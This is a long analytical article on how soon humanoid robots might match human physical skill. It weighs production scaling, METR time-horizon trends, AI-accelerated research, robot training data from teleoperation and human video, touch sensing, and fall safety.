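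The most useful figure would be operator time per hour of robot work, which none of the companies described here gives. In a hypothetical example, if each robot needed three minutes of help twice an hour, one operator could look after at most ten robots, and fewer in practice because some would need help at the same time. If each robot needed that help only once a day, one operator could look after more than a hundred. The two fleets would look almost the same from the outside, but the second would be far more autonomous and far cheaper to run.

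### How fast factories could produce humanoids

Even if robots became much more capable, companies would still have to build them. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research institute Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that the world produced about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output had doubled every six months since 2022. Extending that trend would give about 75 million humanoids in 2031, but they don't trust that projection, because doubling output is much easier from a few thousand robots than from a million, and most of the demand so far has come from buyers who want humanoids for research or marketing.

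Denain and Rivière instead examine what would happen if demand jumped suddenly because robots had become able to do most manual work. In their scenario, this "demand shock" comes at the end of 2027, when output has reached about 200,000 humanoids a year and the doubling time has lengthened to nine months.

They first look at past cases in which war suddenly increased demand for aircraft, tanks and drones. In the most comparable cases, the factor by which production grew each year rose to between 1.4 and 2.2 times its earlier level. A doubling time of nine months means output grows about 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying that by 1.4 to 2.2 gives growth of 3.5-fold to 5.5-fold a year, or about 44-fold to 170-fold over three years. Starting from 200,000, annual output would reach roughly 9 to 34 million by the end of 2030, which they round to 10 to 30 million.

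The second method, based on factories and parts, gives lower numbers. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China if funding is not a constraint, and usually two years or more in the West. Most components are plentiful. For instance, the world makes about 7 billion cameras a year, so even a million humanoids would use a negligible share.

The scarcest components are precision reducers, the gears that convert a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement a joint needs. The humanoid in the study uses six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones, along with other types. Suppliers make about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, so each type limits production to 500,000 humanoids a year. This limit assumes every reducer goes into a humanoid, but other industries need them too. The limit could also be lower if robots had more complicated hands.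 The current Optimus has around 50 actuators per hand, and Denain and Rivière estimate that such designs could require three or more times as many reducers per robot.

Reducers don't need the clean rooms that computer chips do, so suppliers can expand. Existing plans would roughly double output by 2028 and quadruple it by 2030, and a demand shock might raise it 10 to 30 times. Since companies would spend much of 2028 building factories, Denain and Rivière think it is clearly achievable to reach a rate of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible and think more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well.

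The estimate assumes that by 2027 someone will have worked out how to make humanoids capable. It gives the number that companies could then build by 2030, but not the probability of the breakthrough. If the breakthrough came in 2030 instead, large-scale production would probably come after 2031.

Newer figures suggest that output is still growing very fast. City News Service puts Chinese shipments at about 18,000 humanoids in 2025 and expects 62,500 in 2026, which would mean shipments doubling in a little under seven months. The 2025 figure for China alone is higher than Epoch AI's estimate for the world. The two sources may define humanoids differently, for example by including or excluding robots with wheels, so the growth rate is probably more reliable than either total.

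Factory capacity is a much weaker indicator. 1X (2026) puts the capacity of its Californian factory at 10,000 robots a year, and says the first ones went to its own laboratory and internal home tests. Figure gives its capacity as 12,000. Le Fil Robotique's *UBTECH met en service la super usine intelligente de robots humanoïdes* (2026) reports that the Chinese company UBTech opened a factory in September with capacity for more than 10,000 robots a year, some of them on wheels. Agility's factory has a stated target of 10,000 a year, but Denain and Rivière estimate that it produces 150 to 500.

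Tesla has by far the largest plans. Owens reports that most of the equipment is in place for a line that could build 1 million Optimus robots a year, and that Musk expects to need "a year, maybe longer" to reach that rate. If Optimus needed only as many reducers as the simpler robot in Epoch AI's study, this line would use twice the world's current supply of the scarcest types. Tesla would need suppliers to expand very quickly or a design that uses different parts.

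### Numbers and ability

Sales are a poor guide to what robots can do, whether sales are high or low. If a laboratory built 50 robots that passed the hundred-home test described at the start, the claim about physical ability would be true even though hardly anyone could buy one. The pace of production mostly affects how soon such robots would change ordinary life.

Robot production and ability are connected. Larger fleets can supply more training data, and cheaper robots let more researchers run experiments. Useful robots would in turn attract customers who buy them for the work they do. Repeat orders from factories and warehouses are better evidence of ability than total sales, and GXO's decision to extend Digit from one warehouse to three is a modest example.

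Humanoids might also help build more humanoids. Automotive Logistics reports that Figure plans to use its own robots on its production line in 2026. Many factories already use robot arms, and O'Brien (2025) writes in *‘The question is really just how long it will take’* that today's humanoids struggle to match the arms' speed and precision on single tasks. Humanoids would therefore be most useful in jobs that people still do by hand, such as fitting cables or moving parts between machines.

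Denain and Rivière leave this feedback out of their estimates because they expect it to matter only after companies have deployed many capable robots. Based on their figures, replacing assembly workers would probably not speed up production much at first. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take roughly 40,000 to 120,000 factory workers, or one for every 80 to 250 robots, and companies could train them while the factories were being built. To speed up production substantially, robots would have to shorten the slower stages by building factories, installing precision equipment and making reducers, which are much harder jobs than moving totes.

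## Progress in AI software and how much of it reaches robots

A humanoid can send camera images to an AI model in a data centre and receive instructions back, so it benefits each time a better model comes out. The most serious argument for a short timeline starts from this fact. AI programs can already do some software work that takes people days, and the length of those tasks doubles several times a year. If robots can use these programs' reasoning, they mainly lack competent hands, and AI programs that do research could help engineers build those too.

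### How fast AI software is improving

The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it should complete half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, records how long they take, and runs each AI model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve, which can be written as

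p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β·log₂(h/t)))

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts β at roughly 0.6 for the original set of tasks. At that value, a model with a 40-hour horizon would succeed about 80% of the time on 8-hour tasks, but would reach 99% only on tasks of about 12 minutes. The 12-minute figure is only implied by the curve, because METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, which would take many more short tasks to measure. The 99% horizon matters for robots because many physical jobs need that kind of reliability.

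METR (2026) found that the horizon doubled about every 196 days between 2019 and 2025. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that it rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The 12-hour estimate is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left little to set an upper limit. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

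METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published this update on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to a summary by The Information, relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

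The models did much worse when the work required judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Coding is easy to practise by reinforcement learning because a program can check whether code runs, but a program can't so easily check whether a research idea is good.

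Another measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site. Progress on this index is fast and steady, but a point doesn't represent a fixed amount of work, and the index doesn't measure physical tasks.

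AI agents succeed less often in real offices than on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that by October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. On METR's curve, a model with a 40-hour horizon should complete 80% to 88% of these longer tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such figures that benchmark horizons badly overstate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is widening. The comparison isn't exact, since OpenAI's staff may hand over harder tasks as the models improve, but that alone seems unlikely to explain a difference of more than 40 percentage points.

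A household robot would face messy tasks like "tidy up a bit". It would have to guess what the user meant, and no program would score the result. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi's review of OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra, describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. That is one reviewer's opinion, but a household robot would need to work out what people want far more often than it would need to solve extremely hard problems.

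### How a reasoning model directs a robot

Suppose an owner asks a robot for toast. A reasoning model identifies the bread and the toaster in the camera images and divides the job into steps. It sends the first step, perhaps "take one slice out of the bag", to a vision-language-action model, which turns it into movements. When the movement ends, the reasoning model checks new images to see whether the slice is out. If it is, the model sends the next step. If the slice has torn, the robot can try another, and if the bag is empty, it can look in the freezer or ask the owner.

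Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics family uses one model to plan the task and assess progress, and another to control the robot's movements. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 can also follow steps set by a separate higher-level policy.

One reason to use two models is speed. A large reasoning model may take several seconds to respond, while a glass that slides off a kitchen counter hits the floor in less than half a second. The reasoning model can choose which glass to pick up, but a faster policy has to keep the glass from slipping. Psiris and colleagues list slow responses, heavy computing requirements and weak grounding in the physical world among the main difficulties of using large pretrained models in robots.

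Engineers can replace the planner without rebuilding the rest of the robot, so improvements in general AI software can reach robots quickly. However, a planner can use only the skills that the action model already has. If the robot can't hold a jar with one hand while turning the lid with the other, any plan that includes this step will fail.

### Whether better reasoning improves physical work

Adding the plan to the earlier formula for long jobs shows why the benefit depends on the robot's movements. The chance of success becomes

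P = q × mⁿ

where q is the chance that the plan is right, m is the chance that each movement works and n is the number of movements. Take a job with 20 movements, and suppose a better model raises q from 50% to 95%. If each movement works 99.5% of the time, success on the whole job rises from 45% to 86%. If each works 95% of the time, success rises only from 18% to 34%. The better planner nearly doubles the success rate in both cases, but only the first robot becomes useful.

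Researchers could measure the benefit directly by changing only the planner and keeping the robot, action model and kitchen the same. Physical Intelligence's air-fryer test came close to this. A person stood in for a better planner, and their guidance raised π0.7's success rate from 5% to 95%.

This is the best evidence that robots could gain a lot from reasoning supplied from outside, but it covers only one task. The coach also did more than write a plan, since a person watching the robot can spot mistakes early and rephrase instructions it misunderstands. An AI planner would have to interpret the scene equally well to get the same result, so 95% is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast.

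Google DeepMind's tests with the humanoid Apollo suggest a much smaller benefit for some skills. Apollo managed to screw in a light bulb in only 36% of attempts. The task is a single short instruction that needs little planning, so the difficulty probably lies in lining up the bulb with the socket and starting the thread.

Better reasoning could still help here by detecting failures and triggering another attempt. With a 36% chance of success each time, a robot would succeed at least once in three tries about 74% of the time, provided that the bulb survives and the attempts are independent. They may well not be, because a hand that holds the bulb at a slightly wrong angle could make the same mistake three times unless the planner can identify what went wrong and suggest a different grip.

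Many robot failures happen between planning and movement. In the thousand-task experiment at Imperial College London, about two-thirds of failures came from mistakes in locating the object or matching it to a recording. If better vision removed all of those failures and no others took their place, success on the demonstrated tasks would rise from 78% to about 93%. AI companies are improving image recognition for many other purposes, so robots will probably benefit without much extra research.

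Better reasoning would do little, however, for a robot with a slow body or clumsy controls. Either problem may explain why 1X's NEO was slow in its press test even with a person operating it.

### Whether robot skill will grow as fast as software skill

In 2025 METR compared how quickly AI was improving at several kinds of work. Time horizons for coding, mathematics and science questions were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. The time horizon for Tesla's driver-assistance system doubled about every 20 months.

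METR calculated a horizon for driving from the average distance between disengagements, the moments when the driver takes over or the system hands back control. It converted distance into time by assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways, then multiplied by the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. At a constant failure rate, half of all drives of that length would include a failure. For example, if drivers had to take over once an hour on average, the horizon would be about 42 minutes.

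The data came from user surveys and tracking apps, and drivers may switch the system on mostly where they expect it to work. METR thinks Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, is probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo doesn't publish the necessary data. The 20-month figure therefore describes one company's system up to mid-2025, but it is one of the few long-running measurements of a machine acting in the physical world.

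METR's results for computer use are more encouraging for robots. When AI agents had to operate a computer by looking at the screen and moving the mouse, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than in coding, but they grew about as fast, roughly two years behind. In one test, more than 75% of the failures its developers examined involved inaccurate mouse clicks, often after the agent had made a sound plan. A robot fails in much the same way when it correctly plans where to put a plug but misses the socket.

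The doubling rate matters a lot over a few years. Suppose household robots had a time horizon of 30 seconds in December 2026, and a useful robot needed one of eight hours. That would take about ten doublings, which robots would complete in the spring of 2030 at four months each, or in 2043 at 20 months each. The starting point is only an illustration, but changing it would not affect the contrast much. Starting at four minutes would save three doublings, or one year at the fast rate and five at the slow one.

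METR found no field in which progress was clearly slower than exponential, and suggested that even fields with horizons of seconds or minutes might reach days or weeks within five years. But it said it had studied few fields with such short horizons and didn't know whether they would catch up or stagnate. Its data include RLBench, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. METR used the length of the demonstrations as the human time for these tasks, and says it still needs task-by-task success rates to check whether the longer ones are harder.

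The difficulty of practice is probably the main reason to expect physical skill to grow more slowly than skill at computer use. A program can reset a computer screen instantly, repeat a click a million times and check exactly where it landed. METR notes that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, so reinforcement learning can easily improve performance on them. Physical chores have these advantages only in accurate simulations. Robots' skill at handling objects may therefore improve at a rate between those of driving and computer use, though nobody has measured it over enough years to be sure.

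### Whether AI research can speed up robotics

AI could also improve robots indirectly, by doing robotics research. An AI agent could write a simulator that models wet glass properly, or test thousands of finger designs before anyone builds one. Eureka, which writes and revises reward functions, already automates one piece of this work in simulation. If such tools made robotics research several times faster, the slow rate of past progress would be a poor guide to the next five years.

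The most detailed evidence on this acceleration comes from the AI company Anthropic, which gave METR access to internal data and about 15 employees between August and October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI and is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause it.

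A simple extrapolation in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* puts full recursive self-improvement in AI software less than a year away. METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data to further progress over the next 12 months. However, it is not confident in that conclusion, and its view of the obstacles changed several times during the study.

The estimate of a doubling is uncertain. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Outsiders also can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Anthropic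 Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the removals as necessary to avoid giving competitors a roadmap. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research, but also that it was hard to tell by how much.

OpenAI reports that its agents succeeded in 79% of attempts to monitor training runs, but in only 29% of attempts to build environments for training and testing models. Robotics would need a lot of environment building, since a simulator with tasks and rewards is a training environment. OpenAI's researchers credited people with most of the main ideas behind its latest models, although one pretraining specialist said an agent had suggested important ones.

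Before these results came out, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute had asked forecasters about a larger acceleration, in which some two-year period before 2029 would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. They measured progress in "effective compute", which combines growth in computing power with better algorithms. METR reports that in this pilot survey the eight AI forecasting experts gave a median probability of 20%, and the ten superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of accurate predictions, gave 8%. Both groups thought the growth of physical computing power was unlikely to accelerate greatly, and considered better training after the initial phase the most likely source of rapid gains. The survey was small, and the Anthropic findings might well raise the forecasters' estimates now.

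Robotics would probably gain less from AI research than AI software does. If a share s of a project's time goes to work that AI can speed up by a factor k, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project speeds up by

S = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Suppose software and analysis take up 40% of the time in a robotics project, and physical trials, hardware and safety tests take up the other 60%. If AI sped up the software and analysis tenfold, the whole project would go about 1.6 times faster. Even if that work took no time at all, the project would go only about 1.7 times faster. If software and analysis took up 80% of the time instead, a tenfold speed-up would make the project about 3.6 times faster.

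Physical trials are slow for reasons that better code doesn't remove. When an AI agent rewrites software, it can run both versions and keep the one that scores higher. Zhou and colleagues point out that a robot gets only partial and noisy evidence of what happened, so it needs repeated trials to tell whether a change helped. Robot parts also break, and some mistakes, such as injuring people nearby, can't be undone.

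Safety testing also takes a minimum amount of robot time. To show with 95% confidence that a robot causes less than one serious accident per 10,000 hours, a company would need to run it for about 30,000 hours without a serious accident. Ten robots working 20 hours a day would take 150 days, and a hundred would take 15. Using more robots shortens the test, but the company has to build them first, and it might have to restart the test after a major change to the hand or the policy.

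Supporters of a short timeline can reply that the physical share of the work could shrink. A more accurate simulator would replace many real trials, and better-designed experiments could require fewer of them. AI might also invent a hand that needs fewer scarce parts, removing some limits on manufacturing. These gains are plausible, but they depend on AI becoming good at tasks such as building training environments, at which OpenAI's agents still usually fail.

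Even if AI really doubled the pace of progress, robots might not improve fast enough. If AI cut the 20-month doubling time for driving to 10 months, and household robots improved at that rate, the robot in the earlier example would reach an eight-hour horizon in early 2035. To get there by the end of 2031, it would need to double its horizon about every six months, which is slower than AI software has improved recently but more than three times as fast as Tesla's system improved.

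This evidence is most relevant if human-level intelligence means matching people at intellectual work alone. Reaching that level within a few years looks quite possible, although models still lack judgment and most of the measurements come from software and other tasks with checkable answers. The evidence for physical work is much weaker, because better planning helps most where robots already have the necessary movements. The evidence is weakest on whether a robot could learn as fast as a person, since METR's horizons measure which tasks a trained model can finish, not how much practice it needs to learn a new one.

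## Why physical skill may lag behind reasoning

Many roboticists who doubt the short timeline accept that AI programs reason well. They expect physical skill to take longer because robots have too little training data, lack a good sense of touch and have fragile, sometimes dangerous bodies. Some also think nobody has yet found the ideas needed for robots to learn the way people do.

### The 100,000-year data gap

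Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, gives the best-known version of the data argument in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025), an editorial in *Science Robotics*. He estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view all the text and images used to train large AI models. The largest teleoperated robot dataset reported by August 2025 held about one year of experience and had taken a little under a year to collect. At that rate, robots would need about 100,000 years to collect as much data as the large models had.

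The figure is only a rough estimate. The editorial counts text and images, but The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025) quotes Goldberg attributing all 100,000 years to text. Text alone could plausibly account for it. Someone reading 250 words a minute without stopping would read about 13 trillion words in 100,000 years. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) puts the training data of the biggest current models at tens of trillions of tokens, which are words or parts of words.

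Goldberg's calculation assumes that robots need as much data as language models, that an hour of robot experience is worth about an hour of reading, and that companies keep collecting data slowly. The collection rate is the easiest of these to change. At 8,760 hours a year, 100,000 years is 876 million hours. Suppose the roughly 16,000 humanoids that Epoch AI estimates were built in 2025 each recorded 10 hours a day. Together they would record 58.4 million hours a year and reach 876 million in 15 years. A fleet of 200,000, about a year's output in Epoch AI's scenario for late 2027, would take 1.2 years.

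Larger fleets also need more operators if the recordings come from teleoperation. If each operator works 1,800 hours a year, the smaller fleet would need about 32,000 of them and the larger one about 406,000. Potter says that, as he understands it, only a fraction of teleoperated recordings are useful for training. Robots that worked by themselves wouldn't need operators, but companies want the data because robots can't yet do varied work by themselves.

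Goldberg proposes starting with narrow jobs. A company would combine learning with conventional engineering until a robot does one job well enough to sell, then use data from that work to teach it related jobs. He gives the example of Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, whose machines collected 22 years of data in four years while sorting more than 100 million packages. The method works for packages, but sorting data is much less varied than the same amount of housework data would be, and Goldberg says that general-purpose robots need varied data.

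### What an hour of robot data is worth

Physical skill may lag behind reasoning partly because robot data is more repetitive than text. An hour of reading at 250 words a minute covers 15,000 words, most of them in new combinations, while a robot that folds towels for an hour records tens of thousands of nearly identical images. In scaling experiments, researchers at Tsinghua University found that extra demonstrations in the same places soon stopped helping.

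*How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* tries to allow for this repetition by assuming that a robot records ten images a second, each containing only one token's worth of useful information. At that rate, collecting 2 trillion tokens, the amount used to train the language model Llama 2, would take about 6,300 years of continuous recording. The article raises this to 70,000 robot-years because much of the recording would be useless. It then assumes a fleet of 1,000 robots and adds ten years of simulated data and ten years of human video for every year of robot data, which brings the estimated collection time down to 0.7 years.

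That last step seems too optimistic. The article divides by ten twice, once for simulation and once for video, as if the two benefits multiply. If the three kinds of data add together instead, each robot-year becomes 21 years of data, and the fleet would need about 3.3 years. Even this assumes that simulated and filmed experience are as useful as real robot experience, which the article acknowledges may not be true if the hard part is modelling how the gripper and the object interact.

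Robots may also need less data than language models because they can build on pretrained models. Benjie Holson, who set the humanoid household challenges, told Scientific American that a model pretrained on text and images has learned what a teapot and water are before anyone teaches it to pour.

### Human video as a substitute

YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video by Goldberg's estimate, and much of it shows people cooking, folding and stacking. He doubted that robots could learn much from it, because software can't reliably recover precise finger movements from flat images. Companies have partly avoided this problem by recording new video with head-mounted cameras, often with sensors that track the hands.

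The supply of these recordings is growing quickly. Yang (2026), in *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future*, reports that the data company Micro1 pays about 4,000 people in 71 countries to film their housework and receives more than 160,000 hours of video a month. Arian Sadeghi, a vice-president at Micro1, thinks robots probably need billions of hours. The founder of another firm, Objectways, finds only about half of the footage usable. Nvidia has a million hours of tracked human movement and has released 100,000 of them (O'Shei, 2026, *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*).

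A million hours is about 114 years. The largest collections are roughly a hundred times the size of the robot dataset Goldberg described in 2025, although they record people instead of robots. They would have to double almost ten times to reach Goldberg's figure of 100,000 years. Potter cites an Epoch AI finding that training datasets for language models have doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. At that pace, human recordings would reach 100,000 years around the middle of 2031.

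The best evidence that robots can learn from such recordings comes from Nvidia. In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language-action model on 20,854 hours of video from head-mounted cameras. Software estimated the positions of the wrist and fingers in each frame and converted them into joint angles for a robot hand with 22 movable joints. The researchers then adapted the model to five difficult tasks, such as separating one card from a deck and moving liquid between tubes with a syringe, using 100 teleoperated demonstrations for four of the tasks and 20 for rolling up a shirt.

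With 1,000 hours of human video, the robot's average score was 0.30 out of 1, with partial credit for unfinished attempts. With 20,000 hours it was 0.71. Each doubling of the data therefore added almost 0.1, and Zheng and colleagues saw no sign that the improvement was slowing. The model's errors in predicting human movements also fell steadily, according to this fitted equation:

L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln(D)

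Here L is the average squared error and D is the amount of video. The paper gives D in hours, but the error would then be negative at 20,000 hours, which is impossible for a squared error. The equation makes sense if D is in thousands of hours, with the error falling from 0.024 to about 0.015. Even then, the predicted error would reach zero at about 3 million hours, so the trend must slow down before that. Companies already have a third of that amount, and Dyna Robotics plans to collect 10 million hours.

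Human video can even be better than robot recordings. *HumanEgo* (2026) trained the same type of policy to serve bread, using either 30 minutes of human video or 30 minutes of teleoperation. The policy trained on human video succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 65% for the one trained on teleoperation. People move more smoothly and pause less when they use their own hands than when they control a robot, so each minute contains more useful movement. However, this comparison covered only one task.

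World models can use such recordings too, and VentureBeat's *Nvidia releases DreamDojo, a robot world model trained on 44,000 hours* describes one that does.

Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* claims that robotics "is no longer limited by data". The company's later announcement, *GEN-1*, supports a weaker version of this claim. Generalist used no robot data in pretraining, only in the hour or so of extra training for each new task. But it says that some tasks never reached a 99% success rate, and that others would need an even higher rate to be useful. Dyna Robotics reports that more human video, with the same amount of robot data, raised success on precise manufacturing tasks from 20% to between 80% and 90%. If independent tests confirm these results, companies could close much of the gap without recording 100,000 years of robot activity.

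### Whether robots need a sense of touch

Video of people shows how their hands move but not what their fingers feel. In a September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that companies such as Figure and Tesla are therefore collecting the wrong data, and that more of it won't make their robots dexterous.

Brooks first argues that human dexterity depends heavily on touch. In an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After the researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long. The hairless skin of a human hand has around 17,000 sensors that respond to light pressure, about 1,000 of them at each fingertip. Some detect steady pressure, some detect skin stretching, and others detect the tiny vibrations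 of an object starting to slip. Sensors in the muscles and tendons measure how far the muscles stretch and how hard they pull.

He argues that learning from large datasets worked for speech, images and text because engineers first put each kind of data into a suitable form. For speech, they divided the sound into short overlapping pieces and separated the frequencies, partly with methods from the telephone industry. For images, they used networks modelled on cells in the visual systems of cats and monkeys. For text, they split words into tokens and represented each token as a long list of numbers, with similar lists for similar tokens. People had spent decades or centuries learning to record and transmit speech, pictures and writing, but they have no comparable way to record a touch and play it back.

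Brooks's evidence shows that touch helps people, but not that a robot needs it. The woman with numb fingertips still lit the match. She had also spent her life using touch and lost it suddenly, whereas a robot trained without touch might learn to rely on other information. Three past successes also can't show that every new kind of data needs the same preparation. Many newer image models lack the structure borrowed from animal vision and still do well with enough training data.

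One reader of the essay pointed out that sceptics once made a similar argument about language. They thought a machine would need experience of dogs, rain and hunger before it could use those words properly. Brooks himself writes that everyone expected this, and that language models succeeded without such experience.

Tests of robots have weakened Brooks's case too. His essay mentions two of Holson's household challenges as examples of human dexterity: hanging up a dress shirt and cleaning peanut butter off one's own hand. Physical Intelligence's robot soon cleaned off the peanut butter without force sensors, but the width of its gripper kept it from hanging up the shirt. Its success shows that some delicate tasks don't require touch. It doesn't show that human video is enough, because the robot had copied teleoperated demonstrations. Zheng and colleagues' experiment comes closer to showing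 that, because their policy used camera images and the robot's joint positions but no touch readings, though it still needed robot demonstrations.

Brooks's argument is stronger for tasks in which the hand is out of sight. He can reach into the inside pocket of his bag, recognise several objects by feel and pull out the one he wants. A wrist camera would help little there. When Scientific American asked Holson how robots could find keys in a pocket, he said nobody knew yet. Plumbers, mechanics and nurses also work by feel at times, so a robot would need some way to do the same to match skilled people at nearly all physical work.

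Engineers could give robots touch sensors. Brooks describes a glove from Pulkit Agrawal's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) with a robot hand attached about 10 centimetres away. The robot hand copies the wearer's finger movements and records what its touch sensors detect, while the wearer feels some of the forces through the joints. Brooks considers this a step in the right direction but says it captures far less than a human hand can feel. Holson says touch sensors are still more expensive, more delicate and much less advanced than cameras.

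Much depends on when in training a robot would need touch. If an hour or two of practice with touch sensors is enough to refine movements learned from video, the million hours of existing recordings remain useful. If the robot needs touch from the beginning, companies would have to start again with very little touch data. A simple experiment would be to train two otherwise identical robots on the same human video, give one touch sensors for the final stage of training, and have both find keys in a bag. No experiment described here has made that comparison.

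In the comments under his essay, Brooks says that current approaches will never learn the tasks, not just that progress will be slow. But he says he objects to relying on ordinary cameras alone and isn't ruling out other sensors. So even if he is right about cameras, a company could add touch sensors and still have its robots learn from data.

### Hands, batteries and falls

Brooks also writes that nobody has built jointed robot fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial work. Factories mostly use suction cups or simple grippers with two parallel fingers, and the German manufacturer Schunk sells more than 1,000 varieties of these grippers. A hand that grasps something every ten seconds for eight hours a day would make 720,000 grasps in a 250-day working year. A laboratory demonstration may involve only a few hundred grasps, so it gives little idea of how the hand would wear.

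Durability affects the price of a robot's work more than it affects the robot's intelligence. A hypothetical $5,000 hand that lasts 1,000 hours adds $5 to each hour of work, but if it lasts 10,000 hours, it adds 50 cents. Companies can also use two-fingered grippers for many jobs, as Physical Intelligence did for most of Holson's tasks.

Battery life is also mainly a cost problem. With Digit's current charging times, keeping one warehouse position staffed around the clock takes at least 1.5 robots, which would fall to 1.1 with the charging times promised for the next model. Short battery life makes a robot more expensive and probably unsuitable for rescue work far from a charger, but it doesn't make the robot less skilled at physical tasks such as folding a shirt.

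Falls are a more serious problem. A person stores energy in the tendons during each step and reuses it in the next, and a mechanical walker can even walk down a gentle slope without a motor. Most current humanoids are much stiffer. According to Brooks, they generally start with a method that uses force sensors in the feet to calculate whether the robot is about to tip over, and often combine this method with reinforcement learning. When the robot becomes unstable, powerful motors swing the legs quickly to regain balance. If that fails, a heavy metal leg may hit whatever is nearby.

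Videos of small humanoids can make the danger look minor. The energy that a falling robot releases is

E = mgh

where m is its mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and h is how far its centre of mass drops. If a robot becomes twice as tall with the same proportions, its mass grows eightfold. Brooks uses this factor of eight for the energy that goes into keeping its balance. The energy of a fall grows sixteenfold, because the heavier body also falls twice as far. Manufacturers can reduce this by making large robots slimmer and lighter. Even so, a 70-kilogram robot whose centre of mass drops 0.7 metres releases about 480 joules, roughly as much as a 5-kilogram weight dropped from 10 metres. A falling person of the same weight releases as much, but people are softer and usually try not to land on anyone.

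Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-size walking robot. He doesn't expect safety bodies to certify these robots for spaces shared with people until someone designs a safer way for them to walk. Aaron Prather of ASTM International, which sets technical standards, says in Deccan Herald that humanoids aren't inherently unsafe but need clear guidelines, especially in homes, where people have no training in working beside them. Some makers think they have solved part of the problem. 1X, for example, says new mechanisms make its NEO robot uniquely safe around people.

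The simplest solution is to use wheels. Holson recommends a robot with arms and a head on a wheeled base, because a two-legged robot falls over when it loses power. A wheeled base with a low centre of mass can usually just stop. Brooks also prefers wheels, though he has a commercial interest because his company, Robust.AI, sells wheeled warehouse robots. Wheels don't handle stairs well, and a wheeled robot could still tip over when carrying heavy objects or reaching high shelves. But most homes and workplaces have large areas of flat floor where such a robot could do useful work.

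Holson also suggests that humanoids could become so useful that society accepts the danger, as it does with cars. In any case, human-level ability depends less on legs than on hands.

### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the best-known observation about this gap, according to *Embodied intelligence in 2026*, a guide for software engineers. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he wrote that it was comparatively easy to get computers to do well on intelligence tests or play draughts, but very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox.

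Moravec attributed this gap to evolution. Animals have been seeing, balancing and grasping for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has refined the parts of the brain that do this. Abstract reasoning is much newer and probably less refined. Walking feels easier than algebra because we aren't aware of the computation it requires. People who judge difficulty by conscious effort will therefore overestimate how close a machine that plays chess is to being able to clear a table.

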